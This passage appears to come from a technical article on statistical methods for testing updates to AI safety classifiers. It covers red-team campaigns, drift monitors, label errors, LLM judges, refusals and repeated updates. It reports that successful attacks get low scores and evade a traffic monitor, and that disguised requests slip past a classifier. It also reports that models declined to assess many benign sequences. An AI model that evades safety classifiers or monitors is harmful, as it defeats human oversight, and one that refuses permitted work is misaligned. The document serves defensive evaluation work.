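A test can measure how attackers adapt by having them make sequences of attempts against each version, with the same time and information for both. But Kaur emphasises that each sequence, or campaign, counts as only one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts, so these tests take a lot of work. If 20% of campaigns succeed against the old version, and the developer wants an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 10 percentage points when the success rate hasn't changed, the test needs about 200 independent campaigns per version.

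A few campaigns can still be informative if the attackers are much more likely to beat a weak classifier than a strong one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one, so a single failure divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded 85% of the time against a safe system, a failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. A developer who reports that "nobody got through" should therefore also report how often the same attackers got through a deliberately weakened classifier.

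### Detecting a change in traffic after release

Traffic also changes after a test for innocent reasons, such as a new group of customers or a new language. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studied whether a monitor could detect such changes from a classifier's scores alone, without labels.

Leong used four classifiers and five kinds of changed traffic. In each run, a classifier scored 500 harmless prompts and then 300 prompts of the new kind. A monitor compared a window of the latest 100 or 200 scores with the scores from the start of the run, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It raised an alarm when the gap exceeded a threshold set from 50 runs in which nothing changed. There were 20 random repetitions for each combination of classifier, traffic and window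 size, or 800 runs in total.

A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream with no change. By this measure, 694 runs (86.8%) succeeded. With the shorter window, successful alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, so every failure was a false alarm, either before the change or on the matching stream.

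False-alarm rates on the unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. The true rates may be higher, because some of the same prompts had helped to set the thresholds. Each stream was only 500 prompts long, so a service with a million requests a day would process the equivalent of 2,000 streams, and even a 2% rate would mean roughly 40 false alarms a day. False alarms were more common when harmless traffic was varied. For one classifier, mixing in sources such as computer code and creative writing raised the rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

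The study is a single-author preprint whose current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one, though the main detection rate hardly changed. A bigger limitation is that most of the changed prompts were harmful and the earlier ones were harmless, so the scores would have shifted even if the classifier had caught every harmful prompt. The study therefore measured how well the monitor detects a change in traffic. Leong does not claim that the monitor detects a loss of accuracy.

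The change was also much larger than a developer could expect from misuse. In the 800 runs, all of the traffic after the change was of the new kind. In a simulation with one classifier, the same type of monitor detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of the traffic was new. In the running example, only 0.01% of requests are harmful, so even a hundredfold increase in attacks would bring them to only about 1% of traffic. A successful attack also gets a low score, much like a harmless request. When Leong streamed 22 prompts that had fooled one of the classifiers, the monitor on that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

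An alarm from the monitor is a good reason to draw a fresh sample of traffic, recalculate the stratum weights and compare the two versions again. The miss rate may have risen even if the monitor raises no alarm.

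## How are errors counted when labels are missing, wrong or redefined?

Every calculation so far assumes that someone knows which items are harmful. That is nearly true for test prompts written by experts. But live traffic has no labels, reviewers make mistakes, and a change in the rules can make an old label wrong.

### Why misses are hard to find in live traffic

False positives are easy to find because they are all among the flagged requests. In 1 million requests with 100 harmful ones, the old version in the running example flags about 5,100, and reviewers could read them all. The 5 harmful requests it misses are among the other 995,000 or so. A random sample of 10,000 of those will contain 0.05 misses on average, so about 19 in 20 such samples would contain none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, reviewers would have to read about 450,000 requests.

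Finding no harmful requests in a sample of 10,000 unflagged ones is also weak evidence. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of all unflagged requests could still be harmful, or about 300 requests, which is 60 times the true number.

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 4 of the 5 misses are among the 5,000 unflagged requests with the highest scores. Reviewers who read all of those, plus 5,000 chosen at random from the remaining 990,000, will find the 4. To estimate the total, they count each miss as 1 divided by its chance of being read, so each of the 4 counts as 1 and a miss found in the random part counts as 198. The estimate is right on average, but it will be 4 about 99.5% of the time and 202 otherwise. The miss they probably won't find may also be the most worrying one, because a well-disguised attack gets a low score.

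### Verification bias

Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. It arises when they check the true diagnosis more often for people who tested positive, and calculate error rates from only the people they checked. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives the example of a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 1,000 people of whom 100 have the disease. If doctors check everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, they will confirm all 80 detected cases but find only 2 of the 20 missed ones. Sensitivity will then appear to be 98% (80/82) and specificity 47%.

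The usual correction, devised by Begg and Greenes, uses the checked people to represent unchecked people with the same test result. Each checked negative in the example stands for ten people, so the 2 missed cases count as 20 and the sensitivity returns to 80%. The correction works only if, among people with the same test result, whether doctors checked someone was unrelated to whether that person was ill.

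Alonzo applies the correction to a study of heart scans in 487 emergency patients, only 78 of whom had the definitive examination. The correction lowers the estimated sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0%. The lower figure depends on the assumption that the 28 examined patients with negative scans were typical of all 407 patients with negative scans. If doctors examined those 28 because they looked ill for other reasons, 24.0% is too low. Without any assumption about the unexamined patients, the sensitivity could be from about 10% to 83%.

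A developer who learns of misses from complaints or police inquiries can't use them to estimate the total number of misses, because the requests reported this way are not typical of unflagged traffic. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking a random sample of the people who test negative. In its prostate cancer screening data, 221 men tested negative on all three tests, and only one had a biopsy, because a computer system had detected something on his scan. Estimating missed cancers from his biopsy would mean assuming that the other 220 men would have had the same result.

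### Labelling only the disagreements

Comparing two versions takes far fewer labels than measuring either version's miss rate. The developer can run the new version on live traffic without acting on its verdicts, and send reviewers only the requests on which the two versions disagree. Harmful requests that both versions miss don't affect the measured difference between the versions, as in the paired table.

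If traffic behaves like the test set in the running example, 20 million requests will include 2,000 harmful ones and about 70,000 disagreements. Reviewers will find 44 harmful requests among the disagreements, 24 missed by the new version and 20 by the old. The new version missed 4 more, or 0.2 per million requests, with an upper bound of 0.75 per million. A developer whose margin is one extra miss per million requests can therefore accept the update. The net-cost test also works here, because it needs only the number of extra misses per million.

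The developer still doesn't know how many harmful requests both versions missed, and therefore can't calculate either miss rate or the ratio between them.

The shortcut also depends on fixed thresholds. When researchers compare two tests across all possible thresholds at once, people who test negative on both do affect the result. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* models such a trial in which those people are checked less thoroughly, and finds that the comparison can favour the worse test.

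### Comparing how much each version catches

If reviewers label everything that either version flags, the developer also learns how many harmful requests each version caught. In the same 20 million requests, the old version caught 1,900 and the new one 1,896. Each version's recall is its count divided by the total number of harmful requests. That total is unknown, but it is the same for both versions, so it cancels out when one recall is divided by the other. The new version's recall is therefore 1,896/1,900, or 99.8%, of the old version's. The same method works for false positives.

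Schatzkin and colleagues showed in 1987 that medical researchers could compare screening tests this way when they had checked only people with a positive result. Pepe and Alonzo (2001) put the ratios into a regression model, so that researchers could also estimate how the ratios vary with patients' characteristics. A developer could use such a model to see whether the new version loses more recall in some languages than in others.

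*Comparing dichotomous screening-tests when individuals negative on both tests are not verified* (1997) suggests another summary, the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive. Keeping the old version would mean about 40,000 more false flags and 4 more catches in 20 million requests, or 10,000 extra false flags for each extra catch. The developer can compare that figure with R, the number of false flags that would do as much harm as one miss.

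However, the ratio would still be 99.8% if both versions had missed another 10,000 harmful requests, which would make their recall about 16%. Neither labelling disagreements nor labelling flagged requests gives any information about harm that both versions miss. To estimate that harm, the developer still needs an independent set of harmful items.

The comparison is harder when each version handles a different half of the users. The developer could compare the number of harmful requests that each version caught, but only if both halves sent equally many, and attackers may leave the service when they meet the stricter version. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, address the same difficulty in cervical screening, where more women dropped out if they had been assigned the more burdensome test. Their solution is to give everyone who tests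 positive the other test as well. For classifiers, the ratio of recalls is then

The ratio is the share of the old version's catches that the new version also flags, divided by the share of the new version's catches that the old version also flags.

In the running example, this is 98.7% divided by 98.9%, which again gives 99.8%. In simulations with 5,000 people per group and a disease that 1% of them had, a simple test of this ratio wrongly passed a worse screening method up to 7.5% of the time, above the 5% target. A score test kept this error rate within the target.

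### When labels are wrong

A wrong label affects d mainly when the two versions treat the mislabelled item differently. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 "harmful" items (2%) are really harmless, and the old version flags 60% of them while the new version flags 20%. The new version does better on these items, but the test counts each unflagged one as a miss, which adds 16 misses for the old version and 32 for the new one. Even if both versions catch exactly the same real harm, the new version's measured miss rate is 0.8 percentage points (16/2,000) higher.

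Errors like these tend to make an update meant to reduce false flags look worse than it is, because a good update will stop flagging harmless items that somebody mislabelled as harmful. They could reverse the result of the running example. Suppose 16 of the 24 new misses were really harmless requests, and the 20 items that only the old version missed were all harmful. With correct labels, the new version would miss 8 harmful items that the old one caught, and catch 20 that the old one missed. After removing all 40 mislabelled items, the miss rate would have fallen by 0.61 points, with a 90% interval entirely below zero.

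Harmful items in the harmless set make an update that catches more harm look as if it raised false positives. This hardly matters if the harmless items are a random sample of traffic, since 20,000 requests would include only about 2 harmful ones.

The developer doesn't have to relabel the whole test set. A wrong label on an item where the versions agree changes both error counts equally, so rechecking the discordant items is enough to correct the difference between the counts. Rechecking only the 24 new misses, because they could block the release, would bias the comparison. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong among both the 24 new misses and the 20 old ones. Rechecking all 44 items leaves 18 new misses against 15 old ones, a rise of 3. Rechecking only the new misses leaves 18 against 20, an apparent fall of 2.

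Blind adjudication guards against this. The adjudicators, who decide the disputed labels, see each request and the written policy but not the existing label or either version's verdict. The developer should also mix in some items the versions agree on, so the adjudicators can't assume every item is disputed. Day and colleagues describe similar precautions in the prostate study. The staff who ran each test did not know the other tests' results, and men who needed a biopsy learned only that at least one test was positive.

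Adjudicators will still be unable to settle some requests. The developer can then calculate d twice, first resolving those requests in the new version's favour and then against it. If the adjudicators can't decide on 4 of the 24 new misses and 2 of the 20 old ones, the observed d is between zero and 0.3 points.

### Correcting labels made by a language model

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use a language model to judge whether an item is harmful. The judge model makes mistakes too, but developers can partly correct for them if they have measured its error rates on a human-labelled calibration set.

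Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models. For harm labels, the formula is

true share harmful = (share that the judge marks − f) / (r − f),

where r is the judge's recall and f is its false-positive rate. If a judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% marks 30% of items as harmful, the corrected share is 0.25/0.85, or 29.4%. The judge's measured error rates are themselves uncertain, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that takes this into account.

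The correction assumes that the judge does better than guessing (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). When r is only slightly larger than f, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which makes the result unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

Even a good judge is of little use with this formula when harm is rare. Suppose a judge reads the 70,000 disagreements from live traffic, recognises 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. It will mark about 740 requests, of which only 40 are harmful. If the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly, the formula gives the true total of 44. If the developer believes the false-positive rate is 0.9%, the formula gives about 120, and at 1.1% it gives −35. Measuring that rate with a standard error of 0.1 points would take about 10,000 harmless requests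 with human labels.

It would be better to have people read the 740 marked requests, which is about 1% of the original work. But they would see only the harmful requests that the judge marked, and the judge may share the new version's weaknesses if both are built on the same language model. Suppose the judge marks 90% of the 20 harmful requests that only the old version missed, but 60% of the 24 that only the new version missed. The reviewers would confirm about 18 and 14. Dividing both numbers by 0.9, as if the judge had marked 90% of each group, gives 20 and 16, so the new version would seem to miss 4 fewer requests when it really misses 4 more.

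*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that evaluators can reuse one calibration of a judge for several models only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. A developer comparing two versions should therefore measure the judge's errors separately on each version's discordant items.

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. To use it for a classifier update, the developer scores items +1, −1 or 0 as in the paired analysis, and gives 0 to any item labelled harmless. The steps are:

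1. The judge labels a large set of items, which gives each item a score. The developer takes the average.
2. People label a random sample from the same source, and the judge labels it too.
3. The developer calculates the average difference between the human-based and judge-based scores in that sample, and adds it to the average from step 1.

Suppose the judge labels 20,000 items written to be harmful, and the average score is +0.5 percentage points. On another 2,000 items, the human-based average is 0.3 points lower than the judge-based one, so the estimate is +0.2 points. If the judge-based scores are nonzero for 2.2% of items, and the two kinds of score differ on 0.4% of the human-labelled ones, the standard error is

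√(0.022/20,000 + 0.004/2,000), or 0.18 points.

The 2,000 human labels alone would give 0.33 points, so the judge's help is worth about 5,000 additional human labels.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the scores differed on 4% of items, the standard error would be 0.46 points, larger than without the judge. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the weight on the judge's labels when they are unhelpful. A recent model may not be a good judge. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better in only 68.34% of comparisons. Agreement on harm labels could well be higher, because harm is often less a matter of taste than the quality of an answer, but the developer has to measure it.

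Prediction-powered inference requires no assumption about why the judge is wrong, but the human-labelled items must be a random sample of the same population. It can't make up for a lack of harmful items in that sample. If the judge fails on a kind of attack that appears once in 10,000 items, a sample of 2,000 will probably contain no example of it, in which case the correction will leave the error in place.

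### When the rules change too

When a developer rewrites a classifier's rules, as Anthropic did for biology, some of the correct labels change too. If the new rules permit general questions about how vaccines are made, letting such a question through is no longer an error.

Suppose the labels in the running example follow the old rules. The new rules permit 60 of the 2,000 items labelled harmful and prohibit 40 of the 20,000 labelled harmless. The old version flags 50 of the 60 newly permitted items, and the new version flags 30. The old version flags 5 of the 40 newly prohibited items, and the new version flags 20. The same verdicts then give three different comparisons of the two versions.

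| Scored on | Miss rate, old version | Miss rate, new version | False-positive rate, old version | False-positive rate, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items, old rules | 5.0% | 5.2% | 0.50% | 0.30% |
| All items, new rules | 6.3% | 4.7% | 0.72% | 0.35% |
| Only items whose label did not change | 4.6% | 3.8% | 0.48% | 0.20% |

Scoring both versions under the new rules shows which one better enforces the developer's current policy. That matters for the release, but the test is too easy for the new version because the old version wasn't trained to follow those rules. The old version misses 6.3% of harmful items, so a 1-point margin would let the new version miss up to 7.3%.

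On items whose label did not change, the old version's miss rate is 4.6%, so the same margin allows up to 5.6%. The non-inferiority test should be run on these items, where it can show whether retraining made the classifier worse on content unaffected by the rule change. The newly prohibited items need a fixed limit on misses instead, because the old version's performance on them is not a useful standard. The new version still misses half of them, although its overall results look good under the new rules.

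Scores under the old rules are worth publishing too, so that outsiders can see how much more of the previously prohibited material now gets through. Otherwise, a developer could lower its published miss rate just by permitting whatever its classifier tends to miss. In an extreme case, rules that permitted exactly the 100 items that the old version missed would give that version a miss rate of zero.

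The developer can show the effect of the rule change by relabelling the test set before anyone sees the classifier's verdicts and publishing how many labels changed in each direction. Error counts cannot show whether the new rules are better than the old ones.

### What counts as a flag?

Even when the labels are right, a system may decline to assess an item instead of flagging it or letting it pass. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) compared a screening tool for genetic engineering with language models that judged whether protein sequences were hazardous. Of the 844 sequences in the test, 482 were safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 were benign controls. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 399 stand-ins and 136 controls, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 368 stand-ins and 24 controls.

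Ali and colleagues calculated the results once with refusals left out and once with refusals counted as hazard calls. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts and shows a third possibility, in which a refusal lets the sequence through.

| How refusals count | Sonnet: stand-ins caught | Sonnet: controls flagged | Opus: stand-ins caught | Opus: controls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
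| Left out | 2.4% | 0% | 28.1% | 1.5% |
| As hazard calls | 83.2% | 37.6% | 83.0% | 8.0% |
| As passes | 0.4% | 0% | 6.6% | 1.4% |

The right row depends on how the deployed system handles items the judge refuses to assess. If it blocks them all, the second row describes what users experience, but it doesn't show that the judge can recognise a toxin. Ali and colleagues regard a refusal as a policy response correlated with hazard, rather than a finding that the sequence is hazardous.

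Leaving refusals out is particularly risky when comparing two versions of a classifier, because each is then scored only on the items it assessed. A new version that refused all the difficult items could appear to have improved. Technical failures also need a rule for how they are counted. In a smaller test of 200 sequences, another model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, caught 78% of the stand-ins that had a recorded response, but only 54% of all stand-ins when the researchers counted missing responses as passes.

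A different problem arises when the main model can refuse a harmful request that the classifier has let through. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of refusal. When the classifier in these tests blocked a request, the system returned a fixed message and never sent the request to the main model, so no request could count as both a block and a model refusal. The researchers counted the fixed messages and used a language model to identify the main model's refusals among the remaining answers. They could therefore analyse stored results without rerunning the test.

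They found that the classifier's share of all refusals depended on what it could read. For each row, they tested the same classifier on 100 harmful requests at a time.

| What the classifier read | Blocked by the classifier | Refused by the main model | Classifier's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
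| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in real use, because an attacker would not supply the plain request. Testing the classifier on that text would make it look far better than it is. In another comparison, one classifier blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests and the other blocked none, although the two systems refused similar numbers overall (100 and 91).

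These shares show which part of the system refused, and Zhang, Guan and colleagues stress that they do not measure how much harm the classifier prevented. The main model might have refused many of the 98 blocked requests itself if they had reached it. To find out what the classifier adds, the developer also has to run the main model without it.

An update can make a classifier much worse while the whole system's refusal rate barely changes. Suppose the old version blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests and the main model refuses 30 of the other 40, so 10 get an answer. The new version blocks only 30, but the main model refuses 58 of the other 70, so 12 get an answer. The classifier's misses have risen from 40 to 70, but the system answers only 2 more requests. If the developer later switches to a main model that refuses less often, many more of those 70 requests could get an answer.

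## What changes with many subgroups, many candidates and repeated updates?

The running example has one old version, one new version and one decision. A real developer may want to protect ten languages, choose among dozens of retrained versions and release an update every month, all of which require more tests. Whether the developer then needs a stricter error level for each test depends on how they combine the results.

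### When every subgroup must pass

Suppose the developer sets margins for both error rates in each of ten languages, which makes 20 tests. The developer can still run each test at the 5% error level, because a new version must pass all of them to be released. A version that misses too much in Polish has to pass the Polish test for misses, and will do so at most 5% of the time. The extra tests therefore don't raise the risk of a wrong release, just as testing a ceiling as well as a margin doesn't. Many people would apply a Bonferroni correction here, dividing the 5% by 20 and running each test at 0.25%, but the developer doesn't need it.

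This arrangement is an intersection-union test. Its null hypothesis is that at least one error rate in at least one language has worsened by the margin or more. The developer rejects that hypothesis only when all 20 tests pass. Zhang and colleagues show that the 5% limit holds no matter how closely related the results in different subgroups are.

The guarantee covers only the decision to release. A developer who also publishes a 95% upper bound for each of the 20 changes should expect about one bound to be wrong, and needs higher bounds to claim that all 20 hold at once. The developer also has to name the subgroups before the test, because dropping Polish after the new version fails on it would remove the only test that protected Polish speakers.

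Requiring an update to pass every test reduces power. If each of the 20 tests has 90% power and their results are independent, an acceptable update passes all of them only 12% of the time. For misses alone, an 80% chance of passing in all ten languages requires about 98% power in each. That takes about 2,940 harmful items per language, compared with 1,360 for a single test. Dividing the original 2,000 items among ten languages would leave 200 for each, which is too few for any version to pass Tango's test with a 1-point margin, because passing requires at least 268.

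Zhang and colleagues simulated updates with 1, 8 and 32 subgroups. Each item gave a score difference of +0.2 or −0.2, and the tolerance was an average loss of 0.02. The harmful update lost 0.022 in one subgroup and gained 0.08 in all the others. The table shows how often each rule led to the harmful update's release, with 512 items per subgroup.

| Rule | 1 subgroup | 8 subgroups | 32 subgroups |
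|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Exact non-inferiority test, 5% in each subgroup | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| The same test, with the 5% divided among subgroups | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse with more subgroups because it divides the 5% among them, so it takes stronger evidence of harm in any one subgroup to block the release. The 99.7% figure slightly exaggerates this weakness, because the update exceeded the tolerance by only 0.002, which no test of this size could reliably detect. But an update that lost 0.04, twice the tolerance, would still pass about three times in four, by a normal approximation.

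For an update that was slightly better than the old model in every subgroup, the non-inferiority test at 5% in each subgroup gave these chances of release:

| Items per subgroup | 1 subgroup | 8 subgroups | 32 subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 512 items per subgroup, dividing the 5% would have cut the chance of release from 69% to 16% for 8 subgroups, and from 24% to zero for 32.

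The test regains power when results in different subgroups rise and fall together. In the 32-subgroup simulation, the chance of releasing the good update rose from 24% to 96% when all subgroups shared the same random draws. A developer could get some of this benefit by translating one set of prompts into every language, although the test would then cover fewer distinct prompts.

A developer who still has too few items can require a pass only in the subgroups where extra misses would do the most damage, and watch the others for clear signs of harm. This supports a weaker claim than requiring a pass in every subgroup, and the developer should say so.

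### When any candidate may pass

Choosing among many candidates raises the chance of releasing a bad update. Consider a developer who trains 20 versions and releases whichever one passes. If all 20 are worse by exactly the margin, each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results are also independent, at least one will pass 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance, with 2,048 items for each. Without a correction, the search ended in a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% significance level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. Their candidates were unrelated, whereas retrained versions of one classifier share many mistakes, so a real uncorrected search would probably end in a harmful release less often, though the developer can't easily know how much less.

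The table compares three valid ways to choose among ten candidates, using the running example's 1-point margin and 2.2% discordant share.

| Method | Error level for each test | Harmful items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Test all ten and release any that passes | 0.5% | 2,570 |
| Test in an order fixed beforehand and stop at the first failure | 5% | 1,360 for the first candidate |
| Choose one on development data, then test it on fresh items | 5% | 1,360, plus the development items |

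A fixed order works because a bad candidate can pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. It is particularly well suited to choosing a threshold. The developer can start with the most cautious threshold, test steadily higher ones until one fails, and release the highest that passed.

In the running example, the new version's p-value by Tango's test was 0.012. That would still be below the threshold if the developer had tested four candidates and divided the 5% equally among them (0.0125 each), but not if there had been five (0.01 each). Candidates that the developer tested and abandoned count toward the total, and so do repaired versions of candidates that failed. Zhang and colleagues treat a repaired version as a new attempt that needs new data or a plan made in advance.

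### The cost of keeping a separate test set

Choosing a candidate on one set of data and testing it on another is simple, but it splits data that may already be scarce. Zhang and colleagues tried it with 1,797 images of handwritten digits, treating each digit as a subgroup with a tolerance of 3 percentage points. After setting aside data for training, development and reporting, they had only 35 to 37 images of each digit for the release test.

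Every proposal failed in all ten runs. In five runs, the researchers continued training the old network on only half of the digits, which made it much worse at the others. In the other five, they trained it on all ten digits, and the retrained network's average accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. The versions they proposed for release, which blended the old and retrained networks, also did better on average than the old one but still failed.

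This is partly because their bound is very cautious. With 36 images, a new version would have had to score about 38 points higher than the old one to pass, which is impossible when the old one is more than 90% accurate. But a better test wouldn't have helped much, because even if two versions agreed on all 36 images, Tango's upper bound for d would be 7 points. Passing with a 3-point tolerance takes at least 88 images per digit.

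Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, a single-author preprint, proposes a way to use the same labelled data for both jobs. BRIDGE is a gate, meaning a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed model update. In its standard form, it works on 1,800 labelled examples that played no part in training the models:

1. Divide the examples into three parts of 600.
2. Choose the best candidate on two parts, and compare it with the current model on the third. Do this three times, so that each part serves once as the test.
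3. Combine the three sets of results and resample them 20,000 times to see how much the measured gain varies.
4. Accept an update if the gain exceeds 0.5 points in at least about 95% of the resamples. Then choose the final candidate again, using all 1,800 examples.

The two-class tasks had 173 candidates, which differed in their thresholds or mixed the current model with other kinds of model. The usual measure was weighted F1, which combines precision and recall. Sunaryono compared BRIDGE with the simple rule of accepting any update that scores higher on the data used to choose it. The table gives the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement on separate data.

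| Data | Simple rule | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 further public datasets | 25.6% | 1.0% |

Sunaryono also added each part of BRIDGE separately to the simple rule. Requiring the gain to hold up in the resamples helped most in four of the five collections, where it cut the share of useless updates by 7.6 to 14.1 points. In the clinical tasks, it tied with the 0.5-point margin. Ordinary holdout tests, which choose an update on one part of the data and judge it on the rest, also had low rates of useless updates, from 0% to 3.2% in the first four collections. BRIDGE had the advantage of accepting 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates as these tests, but it still rejected many good ones. On the 11 new datasets, for every 100 decisions, it accepted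 about 25 updates that really gained more than 0.5 points, while the simple rule accepted about 60.

These percentages aren't comparable with a 5% error level because they are shares of accepted updates, so they depend on how many good candidates the developer proposes. The resampling also tests the candidates chosen in step 2, while the developer deploys the one chosen in step 4, which may be different.

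BRIDGE tests for improvement on a single score, which can hide a large change in one kind of error. In the clinical tasks, the score counted one true positive as worth four false positives, so it improved when the accepted updates added 91 true positives and 197 false positives per 1,000 patients. The number of patients flagged per 1,000 rose from 98 to 386. A safety classifier whose flags nearly quadrupled would fail almost any margin for false positives, so its developer would need a separate non-inferiority test for each error rate.

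The clinical evidence is also weaker than it looks in the table. All of the simple rule's failures came from two of the six data sources, and with each source treated as one unit, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.17). Sunaryono also chose the score for this run after an earlier run on the same tasks, with a different score, failed the study's own criterion.

### Why checking early inflates the error

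A developer who receives harmful items in batches may want to test after every batch and stop as soon as the new version passes. Each extra test gives a worse version another chance to pass by luck. With four equally spaced tests, each at the one-sided 5% level, a new version that is worse by exactly the margin passes at least one of them about 12% of the time. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed before anyone sees the data.

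Simulations of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on separate groups of users, show the same inflation. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, the error rate of a nominal 5% test rose above 8% with two looks at the data and above 11% with four. When tests stopped early only for bad results, the error rate stayed below 5%, but power was much lower. A developer can therefore abandon a poor candidate at any time without raising the risk of a wrong release.

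Group-sequential designs fix the number of looks at the data in advance and use a stricter cut-off at each look than a single test would. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two classic versions. Pocock's design uses the same cut-off at every look, which is 2.07 standard errors for four looks and an overall one-sided level of 5%. O'Brien and Fleming's design starts with a very strict cut-off and relaxes it over time, using c√(K/k) standard errors at look k of K, where c is 1.73 for the same number of looks and overall level.

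The next table applies both to the running example, with a look after every 500 harmful items. It shows the most extra misses (those made only by the new version, minus those made only by the old) that the new version can have and still pass, if the discordant share stays at 2.2%.

| Harmful items so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −2 | −7 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −2 |
| 1,500 | +3 | +3 |
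| 2,000 | +6 | +8 |

With a single test on all 2,000 items, the new version could have up to 9 extra misses and still pass. It had 4, so it passes under either design. If the extra misses had built up evenly, it would have passed at 1,500 items. With O'Brien and Fleming's cut-offs, a new version that is no worse than the old one needs about 1,430 items on average, and its chance of passing is only about a percentage point lower than with the single test. This design is therefore a good default when harmful items are expensive. The developer should still use a score test at each look, because the first batch will contain only about 11 discordant items.

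If the batches arrive at irregular times, the developer can use an alpha-spending function. This is a rule, fixed in advance, for how much of the 5% to use at each look, based on how much data has arrived by then. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes this as a more flexible development of the older designs.

### Looking as often as you like

A confidence sequence lets the developer check the results after every item and stop for any reason, without planning the looks in advance. It is a series of intervals, recalculated as data arrive. In at least 95% of repeated experiments, every interval in the series contains the true value. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) argues that planned looks are usually impractical in online experiments.

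*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops versions for large samples. One standard formula for a one-sided upper bound is

observed d + s × √(2(1 + 1/(nw)) × ln(1 + √(nw + 1)/(2α))),

where s is the usual standard error, n is the number of items so far, α is the error level and w is a constant fixed in advance. Setting w to 6.3/2,000 makes the bound tightest at around 2,000 items. At that point it lies 2.8 standard errors above the observed d, compared with 1.645 for an ordinary bound.

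For the running example, the upper bound is 0.2 + 2.8 × 0.33, or about 1.1 points, so the new version fails. With the same observed d, it would need about 2,700 items to pass. The larger sample is hard to justify for a release test, where the developer can usually plan a few looks. This kind of bound makes more sense for monitoring a classifier after release, when people will look at the results every day regardless of the plan.

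### How small losses add up

Even a perfect test passes an update that is worse by less than the margin. If the margin is 1 percentage point and the developer compares each update only with the version before it, five updates could raise a miss rate of 5% to almost 10%. Someone who makes ten independent attempts would then get past the classifier at least once about 65% of the time, up from 40%. If the margin is instead 20% of the previous version's miss rate, five updates could raise the miss rate from 5% to about 12.4%.

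Updates that close to the margin would rarely pass a test of ordinary size. Smaller losses are more dangerous. With 2,000 harmful items, an update that is half a point worse passes about 45% of the time, so a developer who kept proposing such updates would have five accepted in about 11 attempts. The miss rate would then have risen by 2.5 points to 7.5%, even though all five test results were correct.

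Drug researchers call this "bio-creep", where each new drug is slightly worse than the last and becomes the standard for the next. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in software, where updates are much quicker and easier than in drug development. They simulated a classifier whose updates had to be within 5 points of an earlier version on both sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one.

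In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. In another, the early proposals were improvements, and the later ones alternated between worse and better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Which version each proposal had to match | Steadily worsening proposals | Rising and falling proposals |
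|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

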